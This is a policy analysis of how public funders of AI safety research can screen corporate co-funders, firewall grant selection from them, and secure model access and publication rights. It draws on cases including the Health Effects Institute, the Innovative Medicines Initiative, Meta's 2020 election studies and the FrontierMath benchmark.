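Screening should include checking which other companies each potential co-funder depends on. Two co-funders may run their models on the same cloud service, so a programme that appears to have two independent partners could lose both if that provider stops serving them.

A company can also withdraw for reasons unrelated to the research. Juijn and colleagues reported in 2024 that Apple and Meta were withholding AI products from the EU market, and that Meta had restricted the licence for its Llama 3.1 model there. Researchers whose work depended on such a product could lose it because of a regulatory dispute that involved neither them nor the public funder. Officials should ask which laws, sanctions or export rules could force the company to stop supplying the programme.

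The EU's criteria for high-risk suppliers of mobile network equipment are useful for screening co-funders, because the EU wrote them for goods that are hard to replace. The European Commission considers whether a foreign state could interfere through the supplier's ownership, business ties or home country's laws. It also considers security throughout the supply chain and any risks that other governments have found. The same questions apply to a company that would host a programme's unpublished experiments.

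Officials deciding on exceptions to the EU's ban must consider whether alternatives are available. This is practical but can be risky for a funder, because a company with no substitute has the strongest case for an exception and is also the one the programme would depend on most. Officials who grant such an exception should give it an end date and spend part of the budget on creating an alternative.

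### Making, publishing and repeating the decision

The funder should refuse a company that is under sanctions, won't identify its owners or won't let past research partners speak. For most other problems, the funder should set conditions, such as accepting model access but not cash, or limiting the contribution to part of the programme. A condition is useful only if someone can check it. Officials can check that a company's money pays for nothing in the testing programme, for example, but not whether the company keeps a promise to respect scientific independence.

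When it accepts a company, the funder should publish the contribution, the conflicts it found and the conditions it set. It can keep the ownership documents confidential, as the EU does. Refusals are harder to publish, because a public rejection might hurt a company that offered money in good faith and discourage others from applying. If the funder published the number of refusals and the reasons for them, without names, outsiders could still see whether any company fails the screening. They would have some reason to doubt a procedure that had approved all of its first 30 applicants.

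The check also has to continue after the contract is signed. Tsocheva told Defence Fund applicants that they had to meet the control conditions for the whole project and report changes immediately. It is useful to repeat the check when a co-funder merges, takes out a large loan, or gains a shareholder with a veto or a stake of at least 5%.

Repeating the check only when a company's ownership changes would miss some of the largest changes in the AI industry. Juijn and colleagues note that Microsoft hired 85% of the staff of Inflection AI, a start-up that had built its own models. A deal like that can transform a company's interests without changing who owns its shares. The funder should therefore also repeat the check when many senior staff leave together, and when a co-funder launches a product that the programme might test. An annual review would catch changes that nobody reported.

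### A cloud provider with a stake in a frontier developer

A hypothetical cloud provider offers £10 million in computing credits over three years. It also owns 15% of a frontier developer valued at £200 billion, which gives it a conflict of interest. It still passes the EU's control test easily, because the test covers only who controls a company, and the provider is a listed company with thousands of shareholders, none of whom can block its decisions.

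The stake is worth £30 billion. If a bad test result reduced the developer's value by 1%, the provider would lose £300 million, or 30 times what it offered to the programme. The table shows some possible findings.

| Possible finding | Effect on the cloud business | Effect through the stake |
|---|---|---|
| A new method detects deception in every developer's models | More customers may pay to run the method | Small, because rivals benefit too |
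| The part-owned developer's model fails a safety test | Lower sales if customers leave the developer | The stake loses value |
| A rival's model fails the same test | Higher sales if customers switch to the developer | The stake gains value |
| A safety method works with a tenth of the usual computing | Fewer hours of computing to sell for each test | The developer saves money |

The third row is easy to overlook. A provider that avoids interfering with tests of its own partner still benefits when rivals do badly. The last row shows that the provider has mixed interests, so officials can't assume it always wants what the developer wants.

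Next, the officials should read the provider's investment agreement. If the 15% stake comes with a veto over the developer's budget, the provider has control as the EU defines it, and the funder should treat the two companies as one when it applies its cap on contributions. The agreement may also require the developer to buy its computing from the provider, which would make the developer a major customer as well as an investment.

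This offer is worth accepting with conditions. Researchers can use the credits for theory, open models and new methods, but tests of the developer's or its rivals' models should run on machines the public funder rents elsewhere. If those tests need £3 million of computing, the funder has to find that money itself. It should also ensure the provider can't see which experiments its machines are running, since an early hint of a bad result would be valuable to an investor.

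### A frontier developer whose models the programme will test

The second hypothetical applicant offers £8 million, access to its unreleased models and five engineers. It is entirely domestically owned and has a good record with researchers. But half of the programme will test commercial models, including its own. Reasonable people disagree about whether to admit such a company.

The case for exclusion holds even if nobody misbehaves, because suspicion alone makes a pass less convincing. Suppose readers think a model is as likely to be safe as dangerous, and that a test passes 90% of safe models and 20% of dangerous ones. A pass then raises the probability that the model is safe from 50% to 82%. If readers suspect that the developer's money turns one in four failures into a pass, a pass raises the probability only to 70%, even if they are wrong. A failure is as convincing as before, because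 nobody suspects the company of paying to turn a pass into a failure.

Company money makes every favourable result less valuable because people are less likely to believe it. Britain's government took a similar view of gambling research, where it thought the perception of industry influence was harmful in itself. The developer loses too, because if its model is safe, it has more to gain from a pass that people believe than from having its name on the programme.

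Supporters of including developers reply that a test is useful only if it covers the models people will use. Without the developer's help, researchers might study last year's version through a public interface and publish after it had been replaced. The developer's engineers may also know about flaws in a test that would take outsiders months to find. Exclusion also lets the developer avoid paying for safety research, which seems perverse when it earns the profits. Since the developer controls access to its models, rejecting its money doesn't make the researchers independent of it.

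Most of these arguments support taking the access and the expertise, but give little reason to take the cash. The engineers can explain how the model works and comment on a test's design without their employer funding the test. The argument about paying does support taking the cash, but a compulsory levy would address it better than a voluntary gift. The funder should accept the models and technical help under a separate agreement and refuse the £8 million for any work that tests commercial models.

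The funder could still take the developer's money for theoretical research, but the case for this is less clear. An extra £8 million for theory might free £8 million of public money for testing, so the developer would be indirectly funding the tests. Many readers would also see the company's name on the programme and not check which work it paid for. The separation is convincing only if the testing budget is already secure and wouldn't shrink if the developer left. If the whole programme consists of tests, or if the same researchers would do both kinds of work, the funder should refuse the money.

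Whatever the public funder decides, it should apply the same rule to all frontier developers. If one developer pays for research and its rivals don't, a bad result for a rival will look suspicious too.

### A start-up part-owned by a foreign state fund

The last hypothetical applicant makes software for inspecting what happens inside AI models. It wants to contribute £500,000 and two researchers. Its founders own 45%, a venture capital fund owns 30%, its employees own 13%, and the state investment fund of a country outside the programme owns 12%.

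The ownership chart shows that the state fund also supplied 60% of the venture fund's capital. This gives it an indirect interest of 18% in the start-up (60% of the venture fund's 30%) and brings its total to 30%. Under the industry association's rules quoted by SNS JU, one company controls another if it owns more than half of the shares or can appoint a majority of the board. By that standard, the state fund doesn't control the start-up.

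If the shareholders' agreement lets the state fund block the annual budget with its 12% stake, the fund can exercise decisive influence and the start-up would fail the EU's test. If the fund has no veto, officials need to know who runs the venture fund. Its managers may make all the decisions without consulting investors, or the largest investor may be able to replace them. Even without special rights, the state fund may have a lot of influence if the start-up has nine months of cash left and only the state fund is willing to invest more.

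A bare majority rule is quicker and more predictable, and it spares small companies much paperwork. But investors can easily design a deal to stay below 50%. The EU's approach catches more of these cases, but also many ordinary investors, who often ask for vetoes just to protect their money. A public funder could use the wider test to decide which companies need a closer look, and then consider what the owner could gain.

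The start-up can join projects where the programme publishes everything immediately, because the state fund learns little from them that it couldn't read for free. The funder should keep the start-up out of projects that involve unpublished vulnerabilities or closed models, at least until the state fund gives up its veto. Even then, officials would have to check again at the next investment round.

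### What screening can't detect

Screening relies heavily on documents and on what companies choose to disclose. Officials can find an investor's veto in the shareholders' agreement, but not an unwritten understanding that the founders will consult that investor. A company can also give money to a foundation or trade body, which may then support the programme under its own name. Officials can require applicants to declare such gifts, but they have few ways to find undeclared ones.

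A clean record is also weaker evidence than it seems. A company that has supported 20 studies, all with flattering results, has never had to decide whether to allow an embarrassing one to be published. Researchers it has funded may speak well of it because they hope for more funding, even after it has released them from their confidentiality agreements. The company's files also don't show what a researcher left out of a paper without being asked to.

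Screening would also miss the selection effect that Holman and Bruner describe. A company with acceptable owners, few conflicts and an excellent record can still cause this effect by funding the groups whose methods it prefers.

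## Keeping co-funders out of the choice of projects

A public funder that takes company money needs a funding firewall, a set of rules that stops the companies from choosing projects or approving findings. A grant programme makes its choices in five steps, and a company could influence any of them.

| Step | How a co-funder could steer it | Rule that prevents this |
|---|---|---|
| Writing the call | Suggest topics that suit its products | The public funder writes the call and publishes every suggestion it received |
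| Choosing reviewers | Propose or veto names | An independent board appoints reviewers without asking co-funders |
| Ranking proposals | Score them, or comment in private | Nobody who works for a co-funder sees the proposals |
| Making awards | Pick from the approved list, or hold back its share | The money is already in the pool, and the board approves the whole list |
| Assessing findings | Press for a gentler reading | A committee that had no part in choosing the project reviews the results |

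Each step in choosing projects limits the next. Reviewers can choose only among the proposals that the call attracts, so if a company wrote the call, a strict rule about ranking can't undo the company's influence.

### The Health Effects Institute

The most complete working model is the Health Effects Institute (HEI), an American non-profit that funds research on air pollution and health. The US Environmental Protection Agency (EPA), which regulates vehicle emissions, set it up with the car industry in 1980 because both wanted research they could trust. HEI's *Annual Report 2024* lists 24 vehicle and engine makers as core sponsors, including Ford, Toyota and Volkswagen.

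Sponsors of the Health Effects Institute (HEI) have the most influence at the start. HEI writes a research plan every five years, and it consulted the EPA, companies, campaign groups and scientists for the latest, *HEI Strategic Plan 2025–2030* (2025). The EPA's head and the core industry sponsors must also agree on who sits on HEI's board. After that, sponsors have no say. The board appoints a Research Committee to choose studies and a separate Review Committee to judge the results, and needs no sponsor's approval for either, according to HEI slides.

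The Research Committee works with HEI's staff to write each call. The Health Effects Institute's *Webinar for Potential Applicants to HEI RFA 25-2* (2025) explains a current call for early-career researchers. Applicants send a short proposal, and the committee invites some of them to apply in full. Outside experts and the committee then review these applications for relevance to the call, scientific merit, staff and facilities, and budget. The board makes the final decision. Companies can join a study only as consultants. Government scientists can join but not lead, and only if their agency isn't a regulator. That restriction is sensible because the EPA also has a stake in the results.

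When a study ends, the Review Committee examines the report and publishes a commentary on its strengths and weaknesses. If the Research Committee did this, it would be judging its own choices. HEI also sends outside auditors to check the work, and it publishes all results, positive or negative.

According to its accounts, HEI spent $4.8 million on studies in the year to June 2025, about $820,000 on planning and selecting them, and about $400,000 on reviewing them. Independent review therefore added about 8 cents to each dollar of research. At that rate, reviewing the Alignment Project's £27 million of research would cost about £2.3 million.

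The firewall allows some company ties. The Health Effects Institute's conflict-of-interest policy lets it put sponsors' employees on committees that give scientific advice but don't select, oversee or review studies. The board checks that members of the two main committees have fully disclosed their interests and that it can manage any conflicts.

HEI has published findings its company sponsors had reason to dislike, which is the best sign that the firewall works. In 2000 it published a reanalysis of landmark studies linking air pollution to deaths, including Harvard's Six Cities study, which had found higher death rates in more polluted American cities. The reanalysis confirmed and extended the original results, and the EPA used it in major policy decisions. If the original results had proved wrong, carmakers would have had a strong argument against tighter rules. More recently, an HEI study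 found that national limits on exhaust emissions had probably reduced poor birth outcomes.

These examples come from HEI itself, and they can't show which awkward topics it left out of its plans. But they are better evidence of independence than a promise, because the findings supported regulation that costs some of the sponsors money.

### Who pays for HEI now

The Health Effects Institute's *HEI Sponsors* describes the institute's funding from the EPA and the vehicle industry as typically balanced. The *HEI Annual Report 2025* and the previous year's accounts show that funding for its core programme is no longer balanced.

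| Year to June | EPA core grant | Industry contributions | EPA contracts for energy research |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2023 | $6.0m | $5.3m | $3.5m |
| 2024 | $4.3m | $5.3m | $2.4m |
| 2025 | $2.2m | $5.3m | $5.1m |

The EPA still gave more than industry in 2025 if you count the energy contracts, but those pay for a separate programme that mostly studies oil and gas production. The industry figure may also include some money from oil companies, since ExxonMobil, ConocoPhillips and the American Petroleum Institute are among HEI's other sponsors.

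In September 2025 the EPA awarded HEI a new grant of $15 million over five years, according to HigherGov, a website that republishes federal award records. If the EPA pays it evenly and industry gives as much as before, the EPA will supply $3 million a year, or about 36% of what the two give outside the energy contracts. HEI's rules still keep companies away from proposals, but the institute now depends more on companies' money.

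HEI spent $2.5 million more than it received in the year to June 2025. The deficit is less alarming because it came entirely out of money that donors had given for particular purposes. HEI's unrestricted reserves rose slightly to $2.1 million, though that would cover less than two months of spending.

The public partner's money proved unreliable, while the 24 manufacturers and other industry sponsors kept paying almost exactly the same amount for three years without any say over individual studies. This suggests that a strict firewall need not drive companies away. A firewall also has to protect researchers from the government. The record of the new EPA grant lists "Protecting and bringing back American auto jobs" among its goals. There is no sign that this has affected HEI's choice of studies, but the government might not welcome a finding that favoured stricter emission limits.

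### How the Alignment Project chooses

The timetable in the UK AI Security Institute (AISI) grant notice gives some support to OpenAI's claim that its grant doesn't influence selection. AISI planned to tell applicants its decisions by 19 November 2025, about three months before OpenAI's grant became public. If AISI kept to that schedule, it had probably finished ranking applications before OpenAI joined. But Anthropic and Amazon Web Services were already backers when the call opened in July, so the timetable isn't evidence that they had no influence.

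The published rules offer less support than the dates. Applicants first submitted an expression of interest. AISI then gave shortlisted applicants four weeks to strengthen their full proposals with help from an assigned "Research Sponsor". The notice doesn't say who these sponsors are, who ranks the proposals, or whether the backers' employees may do either job. Research sponsors shouldn't score the projects they helped with, because someone who has spent four weeks improving a proposal will probably want it to win.

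Two provisions could give the backers a role in choosing projects. Under the notice, the coalition partners may consider funding projects that cost more than the usual maximum of £1 million. Companies that apply for grants also face extra terms that depend on the funding partners' requirements. Both provisions may be harmless, since a backer might only need to confirm that it has enough money. But with them in place, no published rule requires OpenAI to behave the way its statement says it does.

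The project's seven expert advisers seem, from the UK AI Security Institute's (AISI) description, to have a role closer to setting the scope than to ranking proposals, but AISI doesn't say whether they see applications or take part in award decisions. It lists each adviser's main post and leaves out other ties. For example, it lists Zico Kolter as a professor at Carnegie Mellon University but doesn't mention that he joined OpenAI's board in August 2024. A board seat is a closer tie than the visiting post at Google DeepMind listed for another adviser. A third adviser, Buck Shlegeris, runs Redwood Research, which works in the field that the project funds.

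None of this shows that a company influenced an award. AISI could remove most of the doubt by publishing a single page listing who scored the proposals, their ties to companies, and which decisions the advisers and backers took part in.

### When companies write the call

The Innovative Medicines Initiative (IMI) let companies help decide what it would study. It was a joint undertaking between the EU and the drug industry, which was represented by its European federation, EFPIA. Its budget for 2008 to 2024 was €5.3 billion (Faure, Dyląg and colleagues, 2018, *The European Innovative Medicines Initiative*).

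The most detailed criticism of IMI is *More private than public* (2020) by Corporate Europe Observatory, a group that campaigns against corporate lobbying. In IMI's second phase, the EU was to pay half of a €3.28 billion budget, and companies and other partners were to supply the rest, largely in kind through laboratory time and staff. The European Commission and EFPIA shared control of the governing board equally. But seven smaller groups developed the topics for calls, and in some of them company representatives outnumbered the Commission's or the scientific advisers by up to 20 to one.

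IMI also had a Scientific Committee that could recommend topics. One of its members told Corporate Europe Observatory that a project useful to society wouldn't happen unless a drug company offered matching resources. Companies supplied half of the budget, which gave them a veto over how IMI spent the public half.

An interim evaluation for the EU similarly described how the agenda was set as "not transparent and too much top-down industry driven", in a passage that Corporate Europe Observatory quotes. Companies told the evaluators that their role was fair because they provided half of the project budgets.

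IMI protected the ranking of proposals better. Outside experts evaluated the proposals while independent observers watched. Corporate Europe Observatory sampled the observers' reports and found them generally positive. But in 2018 some of the experts complained that the need to get several large drug companies to join could make a call too prescriptive in some respects and too general in others. IMI also published the experts' names but not their employers. Also in 2018, EFPIA asked to review the shortlist for the Scientific Committee because it thought the candidates lacked industry experience.

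The evidence that company control led to the wrong research is weaker. Corporate Europe Observatory searched IMI's project descriptions for 25 priority areas that the World Health Organization had identified in 2013. It found nothing on hearing loss, newborn health or severe bleeding after childbirth. But a keyword search can miss relevant work. This one found no projects on ischaemic heart disease, though IMI had three on cardiovascular disease. IMI also funded projects on antibiotic resistance, which Corporate Europe Observatory itself names as a problem that drug companies neglect.

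EFPIA's *statement on the Corporate Europe Observatory Report on the Innovative Medicines Initiative* called the criticism biased and listed what IMI had produced, including 136 validated biomarkers and clinical trial networks with more than 1,885 sites. IMI's executive director, Pierre Meulien, said the partnership had responded quickly to COVID-19, speaking at a Science|Business conference that IMI helped sponsor. According to Corporate Europe Observatory's *More Private than Public*, IMI also wrote to the campaigners, who then reissued their report with a new subtitle for its section on Ebola.

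These replies defend what IMI achieved, but don't explain why companies should draft the topics. The Commission came closer when it told the campaigners that the agenda fully matched the World Health Organization's priorities, but in the same answer it confirmed that EFPIA had developed that agenda in cooperation with the Commission. EFPIA had also weakened the case for IMI earlier by saying that some projects repeated work companies would otherwise have had to do themselves, which means those projects weren't additional.

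The European Parliament's *2019 discharge* (2021), which signed off IMI's accounts, noted a 2017 evaluation that could not show that IMI had given patients new or safer treatments. It also noted that IMI's projects were on track to meet their targets, according to later indicators. New medicines take many years to reach patients, so the 2017 result is weak evidence about whether a different agenda would have done better.

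### Berkeley and Novartis

A company can also gain influence by paying for a whole department. Stanford Graduate School of Business' *Novartis* recounts that the University of California, Berkeley began an auction in April 1998 to find a corporate partner for plant genetics. The Swiss drug maker Novartis won. According to the Los Angeles Times' *Spotlight*, it promised $25 million over five years in return for first rights to license 30% to 40% of the discoveries, while the university kept the patents. California Healthline's *NOVARTIS* reports that the money covered the entire department of plant and microbial biology.

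Many students later said that Novartis had not interfered with their work. Kreeger's *University Bargains with Students' Rights* adds that they were still angry that the university, without consulting them, had given the company the right to review their work before publication.

The external review, led by the sociologist Lawrence Busch of Michigan State University, found a problem elsewhere, in a tenure decision. In late 2003, Berkeley denied tenure to Ignacio Chapela, an assistant professor who had publicly criticised the Novartis deal. According to a press article reposted by CropChoice, the review concluded that there was "little doubt" the relationship with Novartis had been a factor. The review took no position on whether Chapela deserved tenure, but it suggested that the agreement had created a potential conflict of interest among administrators.

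A firewall around grant decisions wouldn't have protected Chapela, because tenure isn't a grant decision. The risk is much greater when a company pays for a whole department, because the department's administrators have a reason to worry about anyone who might upset the company. A public funder can reduce this risk by funding individual projects at many institutions and by asking universities to keep people who manage a co-funder's money off hiring and promotion panels.

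### How a fair ranking can still favour companies

Suppose 100 teams would apply to a broad call on AI safety. Sixty want to make models follow instructions better, and 40 want to find dangerous faults in products already on sale. The two groups' proposals are equally good on average, and the funder can afford 20 grants. A fair panel would award about 12 grants to the first group and 8 to the second.

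Now suppose that the funder, after talking to its co-funders, asks for methods that developers could adopt within two years. Twenty of the fault-finding teams can't fit their ideas into this call, so they propose work on following instructions. Another ten could fit, but they switch too, because their members hope for jobs with one of the co-funders and would rather not embarrass it. The panel now has 90 proposals on following instructions and 10 on finding faults. It judges them as fairly as before, and awards about 18 grants to the first group and 2 to the second.

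The numbers are invented, but the example shows that work on product faults can fall by three-quarters without any company seeing a proposal. Anyone who checked the panel's scores for bias would find none. The call and applicants' expectations need separate remedies, since in this example a better call would bring back only the first 20 teams. The rest would also need some confidence that criticising a co-funder wouldn't end their careers.

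The effect can build up, as in Holman and Bruner's model, because the teams that win grants train the next applicants and provide the next reviewers.

### Remedies and what they cost

**Public priority-setting.** The funder can publish a draft list of topics, invite comments from anyone, publish each company's suggestions under its name, and then explain which suggestions it accepted. This would have exposed the change in the example, because readers could see who had asked for methods that developers could adopt within two years. The process takes time, and HEI's five-year cycle would be far too slow for AI. An annual update lasting six to eight weeks would be more realistic. Officials also have their own interests, so a ministry that promotes AI might be reluctant to study its failures. A public list also changes little without funding. The World Health Organization's priorities were public,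 but IMI still needed companies to offer matching resources.

A funder can protect a share of its budget for topics that matter to the public but that companies avoid. This money must not depend on matching contributions, because companies won't match funding for these topics. The EU's mobile network calls also reserved part of their budget, but did so to favour an industry association's members.

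In the example, the funder could reserve five of its 20 grants for work on product faults. With ten such proposals, half would succeed, compared with one in six of the other 90. The drawback is that the panel would fund the fifth-best of the ten while rejecting the sixteenth-best of the 90, which is probably the better proposal.

If the reserve attracted more applicants, it would probably fund fewer weak proposals. If all 30 missing teams came back, five of 40 fault-finding proposals would win, or one in eight, compared with one in four of the rest. The reserved share would then be limiting the topic, and the funder should enlarge or remove it. The funder could tell when to do this by publishing success rates for each topic after every round. It should also set a minimum score and carry unspent money over to the same topic next year. Otherwise companies and their favoured applicants would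 gain whenever the reserved topics attracted few good proposals.

Choosing topics is harder, since companies sometimes avoid an approach because it doesn't work. A reasonable test is whether success would matter to a regulator or the public. Companies can argue that an approach is hopeless, but independent experts should decide whether they are right.

**Recusal.** When proposals compete for the same money, people who work for a co-funder, sit on its board or own its shares should stay out of the whole round. Reviewers with company ties usually leave the room only when their own company's project comes up. A reviewer who wants to block a study of her employer's model can still do so by giving generous scores to 30 competing proposals.

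Company ties are so common in AI research that a strict rule against them would exclude many of the reviewers who know the field best. The funder can limit this loss by allowing reviewers whose ties ended several years ago, if they declare them. It can also recruit from neighbouring fields and other countries, and pay reviewers for the extra time they need.

Reviewers can separate excellent proposals from poor ones more reliably than they can rank those in between, so a funder can use a **partial lottery** to choose among the middle group. For the Alignment Project's 60 grants, reviewers might have picked 120 good proposals. The project could then have funded the best 30 and drawn another 30 at random from the remaining 90, giving each of those a one in three chance. A biased reviewer couldn't have lowered the chances of one of those 90 by scoring it slightly lower, and applicants would have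 had less reason to soften their proposals to please anyone.

In a lottery, some good projects would lose to slightly worse ones, and a minister might struggle to defend awarding £1 million by chance. The funder can make the lottery easier to defend by publishing the rules in advance and holding the draw in front of observers. But a lottery doesn't change the mix of applicants. If 90% of the proposals in the draw suit the co-funders, about 90% of the winners will too. A funder that can adopt only one of these remedies should choose protected shares, because only they guarantee money for topics companies avoid.

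### What companies should advise on

Funders would still lose a lot by ignoring companies altogether. A developer's engineers may know that a promising method failed in an unpublished test, or that it works on small models but costs too much on large ones. Without such advice, a funder could spend three years of grants on a problem developers have already solved, or on a type of model they have stopped building.

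HEI uses company knowledge in this way. It has set up a committee on emerging technologies, with members from government, industry and campaign groups, to advise on which fuels and technologies deserve study. In a Chicago study of pollution from diesel vehicles, representatives of the diesel fleet industry and local communities guide the researchers. Fleet operators know which trucks are on the road, but that doesn't give them control over the study's health findings.

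For AI research, the best time to consult companies is before the funder writes the call for proposals. Companies should answer in writing, and those that aren't co-funding the research should have the same chance to comment as those that are. If reviewers later need to know whether an idea is practical, the funder can put a general question to several companies without showing them the proposal. Withholding the proposal also protects applicants, whose best ideas might otherwise reach a competitor before the applicants have the money to pursue them.

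## Securing access to company models and the right to publish

Even if a public funder pays for every study and chooses every project, frontier developers still control the models its researchers need. Strauss and colleagues point out that only the developers hold the usage logs, safety incident reports, fine-tuning data and methods, and internal test results for those models. A company can therefore shape a study it doesn't fund by choosing what to share.

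### What each kind of access allows

| Access | What researchers get | A question it can answer | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|---|
| Public interface | The product as customers use it | How often does the product give dangerous instructions? | Whether the model refused or a separate filter did |
| Version without safeguards | The model with its filters and refusals removed | What could an attacker do after getting past the safeguards? | Why the model behaves as it does |
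| Internal activations | The numbers the model computes as it processes text | Can a detector spot deception from inside the model? | Whether the behaviour survives further training |
| Weights | The trained parameters | How cheaply can someone remove the safety training? | How the behaviour arose |
| Training records | Earlier versions of the model and its training data | When did a fault appear, and what encouraged it? | Whether the fault affects real users |
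| Usage logs and incident reports | Records of real conversations and failures | How often do users come to harm? | What the model might do in situations nobody has tried |

More access to a model helps with only some research questions. Researchers need the weights to study how the model produces its answers, which logs can't explain, but they need the logs to count how many teenagers ask it for diet advice.

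A company can also change the model behind its public interface halfway through a study without telling the researchers. They could keep a fixed copy if they had the weights, but companies have good reason not to share them, since anyone who stole the weights would have the whole product. A sensible compromise is for the company to run the researchers' code on its machines and return only the activations. The weights then stay with the company, but it may see every experiment.

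Partial access can also keep researchers from studying the most worrying question. Bak-Coleman and colleagues describe a project in which Meta gives four outside laboratories data on teenage users but bars them from asking which posts the teenagers saw. Meta's own researchers had found that "eating disorder adjacent" content made up 10.5% of what teenagers with body-image problems saw and 3.3% of what other teenagers saw. The outside laboratories can't check that finding or look for others like it.

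Data can also arrive late or incomplete. Academics who joined Social Science One, an earlier data-sharing scheme with Meta, waited almost two years for data. The data left out nearly half of the users with identified political preferences, which came to light after the academics had produced several papers. Bak-Coleman and colleagues found no sign that Meta left these users out on purpose, but the academics had no other data to check Meta's against.

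### The Meta election studies

In 2020 Meta let outside academics study how Facebook and Instagram affected that year's US presidential election. The founders of Social Science One recommended two professors, Talia Stroud and Joshua Tucker, to lead the academic side. According to the Annenberg School for Communication's *Annenberg Faculty and Alumni Lead Efforts To Understand How Facebook and Instagram*, the 17 academics agreed with Meta at the start that they would publish whatever they found. Meta paid for the research, but the academics took no money from the company.

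Michael Wagner, a journalism professor at the University of Wisconsin–Madison, followed the project as an independent observer. He sat in on about 350 online meetings, read drafts and emails, and conducted 41 interviews. He explained the terms to Hendrix (2023), in *Examining the Meta 2020 US Election Research Partnership*. The academics had the final say on study design, interpretation and wording. Meta could refuse a request on privacy or legal grounds, and it kept the raw data on individual users. The academics could check the code and watch an analysis on a shared screen, but they couldn't run it on their own computers. Meta also refused to let them test new features, so they could only switch off or rearrange what Facebook already had.

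The first four papers came out in *Science* and *Nature* in July 2023. The academic team's summary, CSMaP's *First Four Papers from US 2020 Facebook & Instagram Research Election Study* (2023), reports that the algorithms strongly affected what people saw, but that changing them didn't sway participants' political attitudes.

Wagner judged the work rigorous and trustworthy, but he called it "independence by permission" and said it should not be a model for later collaborations. One data request helps explain why. A team asked Meta for data on which users follow each other, and Meta refused. After *Science* accepted the paper, a Meta researcher said that network data would have been possible, because another team was using a different kind. Wagner couldn't tell whether this was a misunderstanding. Former employees had told him that Meta's researchers would answer a precise question truthfully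 but were unlikely to volunteer anything.

The other episode concerned the order of publication. Meta's researchers suggested finishing the on-platform experiments first. They had told Wagner that these were probably the least likely to show large effects, but they were also the quickest to analyse, so the academics had a good reason to agree. Most of the early headlines suited Meta, and its executive Nick Clegg then said that the papers added to evidence that Meta's platforms alone do not cause harmful polarisation. Both *Science* and Wagner objected to his reading. Meta had wanted to release Clegg's statement before the papers, but held it back when Stroud and Tucker protested.

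Meta's own account, *Groundbreaking Studies Could Help Answer the Thorniest Questions About Social Media* (2023), is more favourable and says that the academics had full operational and intellectual independence. The Columbia Journalism Review reported that several of them, and Wagner, said Meta had supplied virtually all the data they requested and had not tried to influence the research. This is compatible with Wagner's verdict. The academics were free in practice, but Meta had decided how much freedom they would have, and they could only request data they knew about.

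### The changes nobody reported

One of the four papers, by Guess and colleagues, compared Facebook's usual feed with one in reverse chronological order. The experiment ran from 24 September to 23 December 2020. Content from untrustworthy sources made up a 40.9% smaller share of the usual feed than of the chronological one, which suggested that Facebook's algorithm protected people from misinformation.

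But around the election, Meta made 63 emergency changes to its usual feed to reduce the spread of false claims about voter fraud, and the paper didn't report them. *Social media algorithms can curb misinformation, but do they?* (Bagchi, Menczer and colleagues, 2024) used a separate Meta dataset to estimate the effect of these changes. The share of news views that came from untrustworthy sources fell by about 24% after the election.

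A correction of that size would roughly halve the normal feed's reported advantage. Suppose 10 of every 100 posts in the normal feed came from untrustworthy sources. A 24% cut would leave 7.6. If that was 40.9% below the chronological feed, the chronological feed must have had about 12.9, and the normal feed's advantage would be about 22%. The real correction may well be smaller, because the changes came nearly six weeks into the experiment and the two teams defined untrustworthy sources differently. It could also be larger, if a surge of false election claims hid part of the drop.

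Guess and colleagues had acknowledged that a different ranking system might have given different results. That caveat is fair, but readers couldn't tell from it that the ranking system had changed during the experiment. The academics had registered their plans in advance, which is supposed to stop researchers from adjusting a study after seeing the results, but Meta remained free to alter the product they were measuring. Bagchi and colleagues warn that a company could do this deliberately to look better while researchers are watching. They don't claim that Meta did, and a company that expects false claims of voter fraud has an obvious public reason to act.

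The same problem affects the project's newest paper, published in July 2026. For three months, researchers removed posts by repeat spreaders of falsehoods from the feeds of half of nearly 16,000 volunteers. Exposure fell by about 70% in those feeds, but none of the ten outcomes tracked on each platform changed measurably. In UTS's *Meta-backed research finds exposure to untrustworthy social media is rare* (2026), the data scientist Marian-Andrei Rizoiu calls the study good science but notes that the comparison group used a feed Meta had already cleaned up. Twelve of the 30 authors are current or former Meta employees, though the lead academics again had the final say on the text.

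Nobody can now repeat the experiment in the United States, because it relied on fact-checkers' verdicts and Meta ended its fact-checking programme there in April 2025. A company can thus make a finding impossible to check, even long after publication, by ending a programme the research depended on.

### FrontierMath

FrontierMath is a set of very hard, mostly unpublished mathematics problems for testing AI models. More than 60 mathematicians helped write it, and Epoch AI, a non-profit that studies trends in AI, announced it in November 2024. On 20 December, OpenAI announced a new model, o3. The Decoder's *OpenAI quietly funded independent math benchmark before setting record with o3* reports that OpenAI's marketing highlighted o3's score of 25.2% on FrontierMath, when the previous best had been 2.0%. The public learned on the day of o3's announcement that OpenAI had supported the benchmark.

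Epoch AI's *Clarifying the Creation and Use of the FrontierMath Benchmark* later described the deal. OpenAI had commissioned 300 problems and owned them. It could see the problems and solutions, except for a planned set of 50 whose solutions Epoch would withhold. Epoch could test any company's model and publish the scores, but it needed OpenAI's written permission to show the problems to anyone else. It also needed permission to reveal OpenAI's involvement, which it received only shortly before the o3 announcement.

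Many contributors to FrontierMath hadn't known that OpenAI was paying for it. After a LessWrong post, *FrontierMath was funded by OpenAI*, publicised this, Tamay Besiroglu of Epoch replied that the contract had barred Epoch from naming its funder and that Epoch should have negotiated harder. But Epoch also admitted that the contract had always allowed it to tell contributors that an AI company was paying. It had told some and not others, so OpenAI's terms explain only part of the secrecy.

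Besiroglu added that OpenAI had promised not to train models on the problems, but only verbally. Even under a written promise, OpenAI could have run dozens of experimental models on the benchmark whenever it liked and kept the design that scored best, which its rivals couldn't do. Epoch's lead mathematician said he believed the o3 score was genuine, but that Epoch couldn't vouch for it until it had tested the model on problems OpenAI hadn't seen.

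Epoch promised to tell future contributors about company funding and data access before they start work, and to publish that information. It now also reports results separately for the problems it holds back. According to Epoch AI's *GPT-5.4 set a new record on FrontierMath*, OpenAI had the solutions to 237 of the 290 problems in the main set. GPT-5.4 Pro solved 52% of those and 42% of the other 53. On the hardest tier, it solved 25% of the problems OpenAI had seen and 55% of those it hadn't. Neither difference was statistically significant.

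These results give no sign that OpenAI gained from its access, but they are a weak test. With only 53 problems held back in the main set, a gap smaller than about 15 percentage points can't be confidently distinguished from chance. A funder that wants to detect a smaller advantage has to hold back more problems from the start.

Keeping problems private also makes mistakes harder for outsiders to find. Epoch AI corrected or removed 147 of the 350 problems (42%) in June 2026, according to the change log in its *FrontierMath Tier 4 (v2)*.

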